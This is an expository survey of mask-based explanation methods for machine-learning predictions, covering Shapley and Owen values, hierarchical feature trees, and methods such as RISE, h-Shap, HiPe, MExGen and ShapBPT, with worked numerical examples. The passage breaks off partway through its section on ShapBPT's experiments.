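# Hierarchical masks for explaining model predictions, and whether the hierarchy can be discovered automatically

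## How masks explain a prediction, and why features are grouped

A mask explanation accounts for one prediction of a machine-learning model by hiding parts of the input and recording how the output changes. If an image classifier labels a photograph "bird" and its confidence drops sharply when someone greys out the beak, the beak mattered to that prediction. This requires only running the model again on altered inputs, without examining its internal workings. Because parts of an input often act together, many methods hide groups of pixels or words and arrange the groups in a hierarchy, or tree. The tree starts with the whole input and splits it, level by level, into smaller, non-overlapping groups until only single pixels or words remain. Researchers disagree about where such a tree should come from and whether an algorithm can discover a good one without a person specifying it by hand.

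### Hiding part of an input

A feature is the smallest part of an input that a method can hide, such as a pixel, a square patch of an image, or a word. A mask gives every feature a number from 0 (hidden) to 1 (kept). When all the numbers are 0 or 1, the mask picks out a set S of kept features, and the masking function v(S) is the model's output with everything outside S hidden. Researchers usually shift v so that v of the empty set is 0, which is always possible (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026, *ShapBPT*). The choice of output depends on the task. For a model that sorts texts into classes, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the logit, which is the raw score of a label before the model converts scores into probabilities. For a model that writes text, it uses perplexity, which measures how improbable the original answer becomes once parts of the prompt are missing.

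A hidden feature needs a replacement, called the baseline, because a network built for fixed-size images requires a value at every pixel. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, consider an average colour, random noise and a blur as baselines. If the baseline is the average colour μ, the mask m changes pixel u of image x to m(u)x(u) + (1 − m(u))μ, so a mask value of 0.5 fades the pixel halfway to μ. In text, Butler and colleagues replace the hidden word with the model's mask token, a placeholder.

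The baseline itself can change the prediction. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of an oval patch of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may well label "balloon". Blurring the hidden area instead creates fewer sharp edges and reduces this problem, but blurring a small region hides little, since a good classifier can fill in the details from the surroundings. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, recommend averaging the model's output over the values that the hidden features could plausibly take, given the visible ones. They argue that this is the only way of removing features that agrees with the standard axioms of probability, but it requires a good model of the data. Most of the image methods in their survey use zeros, a default value or a blur instead.

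The same survey covers 26 methods and describes each by how it removes features, which model behaviour it tracks, and how it summarises the results. Some summary is unavoidable because the number of possible sets S doubles with each added feature.

### Sampling many masks, or optimising one

One family of methods tries many random masks and averages. In RISE, the score of a pixel is the average output over the random masks that leave it visible. With N masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$, an image x and a model f, the estimate for pixel i is

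$$\text{score}(i) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_k)\,M_k(i),$$

where ⊙ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ corrects for how often the masks keep a pixel. The procedure needs only the model's outputs. Its weakness is the number of masks to choose from: an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, and the count of all-or-nothing masks is a number with more than 15,000 digits. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw masks on a small grid, enlarge them smoothly to the size of the image and shift them at random.

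The alternative is to search for a single mask that preserves the output while keeping few features. Fong and Vedaldi call this the preservation game and write it as

$$\min_{m}\; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x; m)),$$

where Φ(x; m) is the masked image, $f_c$ is the score of the class in question and $\lVert m \rVert_1$ adds up the mask values. In their deletion game the aim is the reverse, to destroy the score by hiding as little as possible. They solve both by gradient descent, which adjusts the mask in small steps in the direction that most improves the objective. Their method takes 300 steps, against 5,000 masked samples for LIME, an earlier method that fits a linear model to the outputs on randomly masked inputs. The price is access to the model's gradients, which a user who only sees outputs does not have.

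The constant λ sets the penalty for keeping a pixel, and nothing in the model determines its value. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes λ by fixing the area of the mask. The method finds the mask of that area that maximises the output, then looks for the smallest area at which the output reaches a chosen level. Someone still has to choose that level, but it is easier to interpret than λ.

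An unconstrained search over masks also tends to find flaws in the network. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the optimised mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it put sharp artefacts in the sky and failed to delete the pole. To prevent this, they jitter the mask at random, penalise differences between neighbouring mask values and enlarge the mask from a coarse 28-by-28 version. In *NeuroMask*, Alzantot, Widdicombe and colleagues (2019) add a similar smoothness penalty because people want to see objects and their parts rather than scattered pixels. They prefer it to superpixels, the small connected regions of similar colour that LIME hides as units, because superpixels fail when neighbouring objects share a colour. In one of their comparisons, LIME gave the background the same importance as the golf ball in front of it.

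Even methods that nominally score pixels one at a time group them in practice, through coarse grids and smoothness penalties. This reduces the number of model runs, avoids artefacts and makes the picture legible. The stronger reason for grouping is how the model combines its inputs, which is unrelated to these benefits.

### What a score for each word leaves out

*Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) uses the phrase "not very good" as a toy example. Suppose a sentiment model produces the following invented outputs, where positive numbers mean praise.

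| Words kept | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −0.5 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 2 |
| very good | 3 |
| not good | −1.5 |
| not very | −0.5 |
| not very good | −2 |

An attribution is a score for how much a feature or group contributed to one prediction. The best-known method for computing it comes from game theory. The method starts with no words, adds them one by one, and credits each word with the resulting change in v. This credit depends on the order, so the method averages it over all possible orders. The average is the word's Shapley value.

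| Order of adding | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| not, good, very | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| very, not, good | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| very, good, not | −5 | 0 | 3 |
| good, not, very | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| good, very, not | −5 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | −2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The three averages add up to −2, the output for the whole phrase, as Shapley values always do. "Very" raises "good" from 2 to 3 but lowers "not good" from −1.5 to −2, and no single number can express both effects. Its Shapley value is zero, the same as for a word the model ignores, because over the six orders the single gain of 1 cancels the two losses of 0.5.

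Other word-by-word summaries do not help. Removing each word alone from the full phrase gives −5 for "not", −0.5 for "very" and −1.5 for "good", so "good" now looks like a negative word. If each word is visible half the time, the RISE averages are about −1.1, 0.1 and 0.4, in the same order. A mask optimised to preserve the negative prediction with at most two words keeps "not good". All of these are correct summaries of the same eight outputs.

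What is missing is the interaction, the part of the output that two groups A and B produce together beyond their separate effects:

$$v(A \cup B) - v(A) - v(B).$$

For "very" and "good" it is 3 − 0 − 2 = 1. For "not" and "very good" it is −2 + 0.5 − 3 = −4.5, a large negative value that reflects the negation a reader would expect. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, score interactions by the same kind of difference, but they get group scores by splitting up the network's internal activations instead of masking. The formula here hides everything outside the two groups. If "not" stays visible throughout, the joint effect of "very" and "good" changes from 1 to −0.5. An interaction therefore depends on the context as well as the two groups, and a method that reports it has to define that context.

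### From all possible groups to a tree

Three words have 2³ = 8 subsets, few enough to read through, but n features have 2ⁿ, which is more than a million for a 20-word sentence. Most of these subsets probably do not matter. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) lists conditions under which most interactions have negligible effects, including that the model does not rely on interactions among very many features at once. It also reports that a compact set of strong interactions dominates the predictions of language models on sampled prompts. Similarly, Butler and colleagues found that about 200 interaction terms were enough to match the accuracy of their full approximation on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. But one still has to find those terms, and 200 overlapping terms are a lot to show a person.

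Singh and colleagues saw this as the gap in earlier work. Methods existed for scoring a given group, but none for searching the possible groups and choosing a few to display. Building a tree does both. The process starts with n single features and repeatedly merges two groups into one. Each merge reduces the number of separate groups by one, so n − 1 merges lead to the whole input, and the tree contains n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1 groups. For 20 words, that is 39 groups instead of about a million.

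In the example, the tree that first joins "very" with "good" and then adds "not" has five nodes, with outputs of −0.5, 0, 2, 3 and −2. Reading upwards, "very" strengthens "good" (from 2 to 3), and "not" then reverses the result (to −2). The 2n − 1 nodes range from a few large groups near the top to many small ones at the bottom, so the reader can choose how much detail to see. A tree can also reduce computation. Exact Shapley values soon become infeasible as n grows, but the Owen value needs far fewer runs of the model because it averages only over orders that keep each group of a given tree together.

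The saving comes from leaving groups out. This tree, for example, has no node for "not good", even though "not" and "good" interact more strongly (−3) than "very" and "good" (1).

### Four meanings of "hierarchical"

Papers on masking use "hierarchical" to mean at least four things, and only one of them, nested groups of features, makes a tree in the sense just described. Singh and colleagues use the word this way for phrases inside longer phrases and image patches inside larger patches. Rashid and colleagues also use it this way, for a tree that merges neighbouring pixels into ever larger regions.

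In *Believe The HiPe* (2021), "hierarchical" refers to resolution. The method, Hierarchical Perturbation, masks large overlapping blocks of an image, keeps the blocks whose score passes a threshold halfway between the lowest and the highest, and masks only those again with smaller blocks. The paper reports better maps than RISE from far fewer masks. The output is still an ordinary map with one score per pixel. The coarse blocks serve to concentrate the evaluation budget (the number of masked inputs on which the model may run for one explanation) on the high-scoring regions.

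For Peng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Dynamic Masks for Visual Explanation of Neural Networks*, the levels are rounds of a search. They optimise a mask, hide the region it found, optimise another mask on what remains, and finally fuse the masks with weights that never increase from one round to the next. An image may contain several regions that each support the prediction, and a single search often stops at the strongest. The gain from the extra rounds was modest. On a measure of lost confidence, where lower is better, the fused mask scored 30.1% against 32.6% for a single round at one threshold, and 13.3% against 15.7% at another. The regions from successive rounds lie side by side, so they do not nest. (Within each round small masks also guide larger ones, which is hierarchy in the sense of resolution again.)

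Butler and colleagues, finally, use "hierarchical" to describe a property of the model. Its interactions are hierarchical when a strong interaction among several features comes with strong interactions among subsets of those features. To measure this, they take the k strongest interactions and compute, for each one, the share of the sets obtained by dropping a single feature that are also among the k strongest. The average was above 80% on samples from the sentiment and captioning tasks. They computed it on an approximation of the model, which explained over 90% of the variance in the model's outputs. This finding helps in searching for interactions, because strong small ones point towards strong large ones. But the strong interactions need not form a tree. "Not good" and "very good" can both be strong, and a tree can't include both as groups, because they share a word and neither contains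 the other.

### The standard tests

Most papers in the field judge their explanations by a small set of scores. Two of them, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in their present form, try to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes and not merely what looks plausible to people. The deletion test removes features in order of attribution, highest first, and tracks the model's output; a steep fall, and so a small area under the curve, counts in the explanation's favour. The insertion test adds features to an empty baseline in the same order, and there a large area is good. In the notation of Rashid and colleagues, if $S^{[q]}$ is the top fraction q of the features, the two areas are

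$$\text{AUC}^{+} = \int_0^1 v(S^{[q]})\,dq, \qquad \text{AUC}^{-} = \int_0^1 v(\mathcal{N} \setminus S^{[q]})\,dq,$$

with $\mathcal{N}$ the set of all features, AUC⁺ for insertion and AUC⁻ for deletion. Both inherit whatever distortions the baseline brings with it.

Ranking single features causes difficulty even for the three-word phrase. Suppose the output to explain is negativity, so the signs flip. The Shapley values put the words in the order "not", "very", "good", and inserting them in that order takes the output from 0 to 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The order "not", "good", "very" does better, with 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, because the negation needs something to negate. Such a ranking cannot represent that "good" is worth adding only once "not" is present.

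Intersection over union (IoU) compares the highlighted region with a reference region, usually an object outline that a person drew, and divides the overlap of the two by their combined area. A score of 1 is a perfect match. IoU measures agreement with the outline rather than faithfulness. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. An explanation that correctly highlights the road would get a lower score.

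All these scores apply to a finished map or ranking of features, but a tree has to exist before it can help produce one. Ten features allow more than 34 million different binary trees. The phrase "not very good" allows three, one for each pair of words that could merge first, and a reader's account of what the model did with "very" would depend on which tree they saw. Researchers disagree about where the tree should come from. Some fix it in advance, for instance by repeatedly halving an image. Others derive it from the colours and edges of the input, build it from the model's responses to masks, or train a system to propose the groups. Some doubt that any single tree is enough.

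## The case for fixing the hierarchy in advance

The simplest way to get a tree is to choose a rule for building it before running the model. For a photograph, the rule can be to cut the rectangle in half across its longer side, then cut each piece the same way until only single pixels remain. For a document, it can be to divide the text into paragraphs, then sentences, then words. Such a rule only determines which groups of inputs a method will examine, and isn't meant to describe how the model groups them. It has some advantages that more elaborate trees lack.

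A fixed tree takes almost no computation to build and is the same for every model. If two classifiers disagree about a photograph and both explanations use the same rectangles, the difference between the explanations comes from the classifiers. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) warns that when a method treats groups as units, changing the grouping changes the quantities from which it computes the scores, so scores from different groupings are not directly comparable. A method that builds a new tree for each model always has this problem. A fixed tree helps less with comparisons between inputs, because the top left quarter of one photograph usually has little to do with the top left quarter of another.

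A tree fixed in advance also cannot overfit to noise in the model's outputs. Masked inputs often look unlike anything in the training data, so some of the model's outputs on them are arbitrary. Even a small input has millions of possible trees, so a search for the best one will probably find some that match these arbitrary outputs, much as Fong and Vedaldi's unconstrained masks exploited flaws in the network. A fixed tree of rectangles avoids this problem, although it may match the model badly.

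### The Owen value on a given tree

Once there is a tree, the usual way to score features on it is the Owen value. Rashid and colleagues derive it from the Shapley value. Suppose the features in a set Q are already visible. The Shapley value of feature i among the n features in $\mathcal{N}$ is then

$$\varphi_i(Q,\mathcal{N})=\sum_{S\subseteq \mathcal{N}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\,\bigl[v(Q\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(Q\cup S)\bigr].$$

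The weight corresponds to adding the features in a random order. Feature i is equally likely to take any of the n positions, and for each position, every set S of the right size is equally likely to come before it.

Now take a group T that splits into m subgroups, with i in the subgroup $T_j$. The Owen value averages over subgroups in the same way, on the condition that each of the other subgroups is either entirely visible or entirely hidden. It then repeats the procedure inside $T_j$:

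$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\sum_{U}\frac{1}{m\binom{m-1}{|U|}}\,\Omega_i(Q\cup Q_U,\,T_j),$$

where U runs over all collections of the other subgroups and $Q_U$ contains their features. In a binary tree there is only one other subgroup, so U either contains it or is empty, and both weights are ½. With i in $T_1$, the formula becomes

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1) & \text{if } T \text{ splits into } T_1 \text{ and } T_2,\\[4pt] \dfrac{v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)}{|T|} & \text{if } T \text{ does not split.}\end{cases}$$

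The second line shares the effect of an unsplit group equally among its features. The Owen value of i is $\Omega_i(\varnothing,\mathcal{N})$.

One tree for "not very good" separates "not" from the pair "very good". It excludes the two orders in which "not" is added between the other two words, leaving four. "Not" contributes −0.5 when it is added first and −2 − 3 = −5 when it is added last, so its Owen value is the average, −2.75. The four contributions of "very" are 0, 1, 0 and −0.5, which average to 0.125. Those of "good" are 2, 3, −1 and −1.5, which average to 0.625. The other two trees give different scores.

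| Tree | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| {not}, {very, good} | −2.75 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| {not, very}, {good} | −2.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| {not, good}, {very} | −2.375 | −0.25 | 0.625 |
| No tree (Shapley value) | −2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every row still adds up to −2, but the score for "good" is two and a half times as large on the first tree as on the second, and the score for "very" changes sign on the third. Choosing a tree in advance therefore partly determines the scores. The Shapley values are the averages of the three rows above them, because each of the six orders is missing from exactly one tree.

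A hierarchy can also break ties arbitrarily. Naudot and colleagues show that the Owen value, like the Shapley value, produces scores that add up to the total and gives zero to a feature that never changes the output. But it loses symmetry, the rule that two features with the same effect in every context get the same score. Suppose a detector outputs 1 whenever it sees at least two of three image patches. The Shapley value gives each patch a third. With a tree that pairs the second and third patches, the Owen value gives those two a half each and the first patch nothing, even though all three affect the output in the same way.

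(The original Owen value has only two levels, groups and members. A proposal on GitHub to extend the SHAP software points out that the version for deeper trees is properly the Winter value. Rashid and colleagues, like SHAP itself, use "Owen" for both.)

### What a full expansion costs

When the method splits a group T in the context Q, it already knows v(Q) and v(Q ∪ T). It needs two more runs of the model, for v(Q ∪ T₁) and v(Q ∪ T₂). The split leaves four smaller problems: T₁ with T₂ hidden, T₁ with T₂ visible, and the same two for T₂. If a(d) is the number of runs for a balanced tree with d levels of splits, then

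$$a(d)=4\,a(d-1)+2,\qquad a(0)=0,$$

and therefore

$$a(d)=2\,(1+4+\dots+4^{d-1})=\tfrac{2}{3}\,(4^d-1).$$

The first few values are 2, 10, 42 and 170. (Rashid and colleagues print d − 1 in place of d in the last exponent, which would make the first split free.)

A balanced tree over n features has log₂ n levels, so the method needs about two thirds of n² model runs. SHAP's *Exact explainer* notebook likewise gives quadratic growth for Owen values, compared with 2ⁿ for Shapley values. With four features, the ten runs plus the empty and full inputs cover 12 of the 16 possible subsets. The method never tries the other four, which contain exactly one feature from each half. With eight features, it covers 44 of the 256 subsets.

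Even with this enormous saving, explaining a 224 by 224 image pixel by pixel would still take about 1.7 billion runs, which is too many. In practice, methods that use a fixed tree expand only part of it, and they differ mainly in how they choose that part.

### Spending a limited budget

SHAP, a software package for Shapley-based explanations, implements the method as the Partition Explainer. For images, it commonly uses the tree of repeated halves. In one version of its source code, the default limit is 500 model runs, including one on the empty input and one on the full input. The program keeps a queue of groups, each with a context, and ranks them by how much the output changes when the group appears, multiplied by the group's weight in the average. It splits the top-ranked group, which takes two runs, and returns the parts to the queue. When it reaches the limit, it passes the credit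 of each remaining group down to the features inside that group.

With the tree {not}, {very, good} and equal sharing inside unsplit groups, the scores develop as follows.

| Runs so far | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 6 | −2.75 | −0.125 | 0.875 |
| 8 | −2.75 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

After four runs, the program has split only the whole phrase. It next splits "very good" with "not" hidden, because the pair has the larger effect there, and then with "not" visible. The score of "not" and the combined score of "very good" (0.75) are correct from the first row onwards. This is a strength of computing on a tree, since more runs add detail without changing the scores of the larger groups. But the score of "very" changes sign twice, so the scores within a pair can mislead until its split is finished.

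SHAP's *Partition explainer*, another notebook, accepts unfinished groups for text and images, where it makes sense to credit a chunk of neighbouring words or pixels as a whole, but advises against them for tabular data. The ranking has another weakness with any kind of input. If one part of a block raises the output by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the block may seem to have no effect, and the program will leave it unsplit until it has dealt with everything else.

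The code also has an option that greatly reduces the number of runs by examining each group only with its sibling present or only with it hidden, instead of both ways. Each split then leaves two smaller problems instead of four, and the full tree takes 2(n − 1) runs, or about 100,000 for the image above. The method assigns any interaction between parts to the group that contains them. With siblings hidden, the phrase breaks down into the single-word outputs, which are −0.5 for "not", 0 for "very" and 2 for "good", and the tree's two interactions, which are 1 for "very good" and −4.5 for the whole phrase. For a reader who wants to know how the words combine, this is arguably a better display than the Owen values, which distribute the interactions among the words.

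### Discarding regions: h-Shap

Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, reduce the computation further by assuming more about the model. Their method, h-Shap, is for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a blood smear contains an infected cell. It relies on the multiple-instance assumption that the answer is yes exactly when at least one part of the image would be enough for a yes by itself, as a single infected cell would be.

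If this holds, an area without an infected cell has a Shapley value of zero, and so does every smaller area inside it. h-Shap divides the image into quadrants and runs the model on all 2⁴ = 16 combinations of them, which gives the exact Shapley value of each quadrant. It discards quadrants whose value does not exceed a threshold τ and divides the rest again, hiding everything outside them, until the regions reach a minimum size of s pixels. All pixels in the surviving regions get the same score, and the scores add up to 1. With τ = 0 and s = 1, these scores are the true Shapley values, since the relevant pixels are interchangeable.

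When each region splits into γ parts and k of the smallest regions are relevant, the number of model runs is at most

$$2^{\gamma}\,k\,\log_{\gamma} n.$$

For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels repeatedly split into quadrants, that is 160 runs for each relevant region. Computing all the Owen values on a balanced binary tree over the same pixels would take more than 700 billion runs. A larger s requires fewer runs but quickly weakens the guarantee. The cosine similarity between the map and the true Shapley values (1 means that they are proportional) is guaranteed to be at least 1/√s, which is 0.25 for regions of 16 pixels, although it may be higher.

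Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on three tasks. In the first, they generated images of 100 by 120 pixels with coloured shapes and trained a small network to detect whether any shape was a cross. In the second, a network had to detect one stage of the malaria parasite in 1,328 blood smear images of 1,200 by 1,600 pixels. In the third, a network had to detect green traffic lights in frames from a car's camera. The networks were more than 99% accurate on the first two tasks and about 95% accurate on the third. The comparison used 600 images with crosses, 112 blood smears and 300 traffic scenes, all of which the networks had correctly labelled as positive.

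The F1 score measured how well each map covered the crosses, cells or lights without covering anything else. h-Shap scored higher than the other Shapley-based methods, including the Partition Explainer, and ran ten to a hundred times faster. Only Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal activations and gradients, was faster, but its maps were less accurate. Other methods did worse on images with one cross than on images with six, while h-Shap did equally well on both.

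This is good evidence for a fixed grid, but all three tasks fit the assumption, and the method fails when the assumption does not hold. On a blood smear, the map broke down once the regions shrank to 5 by 5 pixels, because the network cannot recognise a parasite from a fragment of a cell. The same problem would occur at a much larger scale with a model that needs two distant parts together. Suppose it recognises a face only when both eyes are visible, and the eyes lie in different quadrants. h-Shap keeps both quadrants in the first round. In the second, it searches inside each quadrant with the other hidden, so the output stays at zero and the search finds nothing.

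Rashid and colleagues left h-Shap out of their experiments because it handles only masking functions whose value is either 0 or 1 (binary-valued games). h-Shap therefore cannot show that one region counts twice as much as another, or that a region counts against the prediction, as "not" does in the example. Teneggi and colleagues extend it to several labels by asking a separate yes-or-no question for each, and demonstrate this on two types of infected cell with a network that was about 87% accurate on each.

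### Hiding one block at a time: HiPe

Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe), the method from *Believe The HiPe*, does not need this assumption or compute Shapley values. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it starts with 49 overlapping blocks of 56 by 56 pixels. It replaces one block at a time with the block's average colour, leaves the rest of the image visible and adds any drop in the model's output to the map. Each later round halves the width of the blocks and tests only the areas above the midpoint of the map's range. HiPe stops when no block passes this threshold or the blocks are down to 4 by 4 pixels.

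The threshold is the midpoint rather than the average because a single very high value raises the midpoint much more. When only a small region matters, most of the image therefore drops out after the first round. The threshold also adapts to each image, and the user doesn't have to guess how many masks will be enough.

The paper compares HiPe with other methods on two standard photo datasets, COCO and VOC. Besides insertion and deletion, it uses the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of the map lies on the labelled object. Extremal Perturbation optimises a mask of fixed area.

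| Method | Seconds per image (COCO) | Pointing game, COCO / VOC (%) | Insertion (COCO) | Deletion (COCO, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPe | 0.94 | 54.6 / 85.6 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| RISE | 25.87 | 55.6 / 88.9 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 53.4 | 55.7 / 86.3 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 57.3 / 90.4 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

HiPe was about 27 times faster than RISE and 57 times faster than Extremal Perturbation, and its maps were about as good. It led on insertion but trailed RISE on deletion and in the pointing game. Grad-CAM was faster still, but it requires access to the network's internals. The case for HiPe is strongest for models that expose only their outputs, and for images so large that using thousands of random masks is impractical.

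HiPe and h-Shap fail in opposite cases. HiPe finds both eyes in the face example, since hiding either one destroys the prediction. But if an image contains two crosses and one is enough, hiding either cross changes nothing, and HiPe can miss both unless a single block covers them. *Believe The HiPe* acknowledges this kind of failure with the example of a microwave and an oven whose combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. h-Shap finds the crosses but fails on the eyes. Both failures depend on whether the method tests a region with the rest of the image visible or hidden, so a different tree would not necessarily help. The Owen value averages over both contexts at every split, which is a good reason to use it when there is enough compute for the extra runs.

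### Paragraphs, sentences and words

People already divide text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses these units in MExGen, a framework that explains a summary or an answer by scoring parts of the prompt. MExGen scores the coarse units first, then splits only a few high-scoring sentences into smaller units. To turn generated text into a number, it uses the probability of the original answer or, if the model returns only text, the similarity between the new answer and the original.

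For a prompt of 30 sentences with 20 words each, hiding each word once takes 600 runs. Starting with sentences takes only 79, because the first round hides each of the 30 sentences once and the second hides each of the 20 words in the top sentence and each of the other 29 sentences. MExGen can also use more careful scoring methods, as long as the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units. One is a local version of the Shapley value that hides a unit only in combination with its near neighbours. This limits the number of runs but leaves out interactions between distant sentences.

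These units are less strictly fixed than the halves of an image, because a language parser has to read the text to find the sentences and phrases. But the rule is the same for every prompt and doesn't depend on the model's responses, which seems a reasonable compromise. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that the model's own tokens, the word fragments it divides its input into, can be too fine to be useful. In some tasks the prompt also has an obvious top level, such as a set of retrieved documents.

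Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on summarisation and question answering, with models of up to 20 billion parameters. It identified the parts of the input that mattered most to the output more reliably than a version of LIME and a version of SHAP's Partition Explainer. This result supports the framework as a whole more than the choice of units. The LIME version received the same sentences and words as MExGen, so MExGen's advantage over it must come from the scoring.

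*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies MExGen, an existing method for this kind of refinement, to three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answer questions about a passage. The method scores each sentence in the passage, then scores the words in the top-scoring sentence. This suits questions that can be answered from one sentence. If the model had to combine two sentences, the words in the lower-scoring one would not be scored individually.

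### Objects that cross the grid

The obvious objection to a grid is that it ignores the image's content. If the first cut separates a bird's head from its body, the smallest group that contains the whole bird is the whole image. Rashid and colleagues consider a tree good if it reaches the relevant regions in as few cuts as possible, which a grid does not do.

The grid can be refined down to single pixels, and because any shape is a union of small enough squares, the map will follow the bird's outline with enough refinement. The tree will still have no single group for the bird, however, and the refinement takes many model runs. Following one block through d levels of halving in every context takes 2(2^d − 1) runs. Reaching a block of 14 by 14 pixels in an image of 224 by 224 takes eight levels and 510 runs, slightly more than the default budget in SHAP. Reaching one pixel takes 16 levels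 and 131,070 runs. An object 100 pixels across has about 30 of the 14-by-14 blocks along its border, and although these blocks share some runs, each needs many of its own.

Some ways to soften the borders take less computation. HiPe overlaps its blocks so that a feature on the edge of one lies further inside another, which increases the number of blocks in the first round from 16 to 49. Teneggi and colleagues suggest shifting the whole grid several times and averaging the maps. They therefore consider the problem minor, but each shift requires another full explanation, and their experiments use the plain quadrants.

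Rashid and colleagues measured how much less efficient the grid is than a tree that follows the image's colours. In their cleanest experiment, they replaced the network with an artificial model whose output is the share of the object's pixels that are visible. This model is linear, and according to SHAP's documentation, Owen values equal Shapley values for linear models. Every tree therefore reaches the same scores eventually, and the comparison shows only how quickly each one does so. With budgets from 100 to 2,000 runs on 574 images, the grid needed far more runs to match the colour-based tree. The setup favours colour, because object borders often coincide with changes of colour, but it shows that the grid wastes a substantial number of runs.

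The results were less one-sided when Rashid and colleagues explained the predictions of a real network, the standard image classifier ResNet50, on the same images. The grid scored slightly better on insertion and worse on deletion. The colour-based tree did particularly well at matching the outlines people had drawn. But a network that recognises a bird by its beak may not use the rest of the outline, so a tree that finds whole objects sooner is not necessarily closer to what the network computes.

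## The case for taking the hierarchy from the input

Pixels of one object, or words of one phrase, probably affect a model's prediction together. Software can find objects and phrases automatically, so it can build a tree from the input before anyone runs the model. Such a tree fits each photograph or sentence better than a grid does. Like a grid, it cannot overfit to noise in the model's outputs, and it is the same for any two models that receive the same input.

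In ShapBPT, the best-developed version for images, Rashid and colleagues make a slightly different assumption. They expect neighbouring pixels of similar colour to have similar Shapley values, whether or not they interact. The Owen value shares an unsplit group's credit equally among its pixels, so stopping the splitting early does no harm if those pixels should get equal credit anyway. This holds for a patch of irrelevant sky, where every pixel should score near zero.

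### Merging pixels by colour

ShapBPT builds a binary partition tree, a structure that engineers first used to describe images at several scales. Each pixel starts as its own group. The algorithm computes a distance for every pair of adjacent groups, merges the pair with the smallest distance, updates the distances around the new group and repeats. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it reaches the root after 50,175 merges, without running the model once. The distance is

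$$\text{dist}(T_i,T_j)=\text{clr}^2(T_i,T_j)\cdot \text{area}(T_i,T_j)\cdot\sqrt{\text{pr}(T_i,T_j)}.$$

All three terms describe the region that the merge would create. The first is the sum of the squared ranges of the colour channels, where a channel's range is its highest value minus its lowest. The other two are the number of pixels and the perimeter.

Take a row of four grey pixels with brightness 10, 12, 50 and 95, and a single colour channel.

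| Step | Possible merge | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 and 12 | 20 |
| 1 | 12 and 50 | 7,074 |
| 1 | 50 and 95 | 9,920 |
| 2 | {10, 12} and 50 | 13,576 |
| 2 | 50 and 95 | 9,920 |

The first step joins the two dark pixels. The second joins 50 with 95, although 50 is closer in brightness to the dark pair, because the area term penalises merging with the larger group. This penalty keeps the tree roughly balanced, so a small region is only a few cuts from the root.

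The colour term uses the full range within a region rather than the difference between averages. A ball lit from one side may therefore be split into several groups, even if every pixel closely matches its neighbours. In a perfectly uniform area, the distance is zero at any size, so the whole area merges early.

Once the tree is complete, ShapBPT computes Owen values on it with a limited number of model runs, two per split. Rashid and colleagues give two incompatible rules for choosing which group to split next. According to their main text, the method splits the group with the largest sum of Shapley values. Their pseudocode instead prioritizes groups by their weight in the average, which starts at 1 and halves with every split.

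Under the first rule, the model's outputs guide the search, so the method can follow one branch down to a bird's beak. Under the second, the outputs have no influence, and the method works through the tree level by level. A budget of 100 runs would allow about 50 splits, enough for three full levels (1 + 4 + 16 = 21 splits) and part of a fourth. The pseudocode is probably incomplete, since Rashid and colleagues call the method conceptually equivalent to SHAP's Partition Explainer, which does take the outputs into account. But someone who implemented the pseudocode as printed would get the level-by-level search.

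### How well the colour tree performs

Besides the artificial model from the previous section, Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT on six tasks.

| Task | Model | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet-S50) | ResNet50 | 574 |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet-S50) | SwinViT | 621 |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet-S50) | ViT-Base16 | 593 |
| Detecting objects (MS-COCO) | Yolo11s | 274 |
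| Recognising brown hair and eyeglasses (CelebA) | convolutional network | 400, 106 or 436 |
| Finding defects in hazelnuts (MVTec) | VAE-GAN | 280 |

The paper gives three different sample sizes for the face experiment. SwinViT and ViT-Base16 are vision transformers, which can often recognise an object with part of it missing. The VAE-GAN reconstructs a photograph of a hazelnut as if it had no defects, and the value to explain is the reconstruction error.

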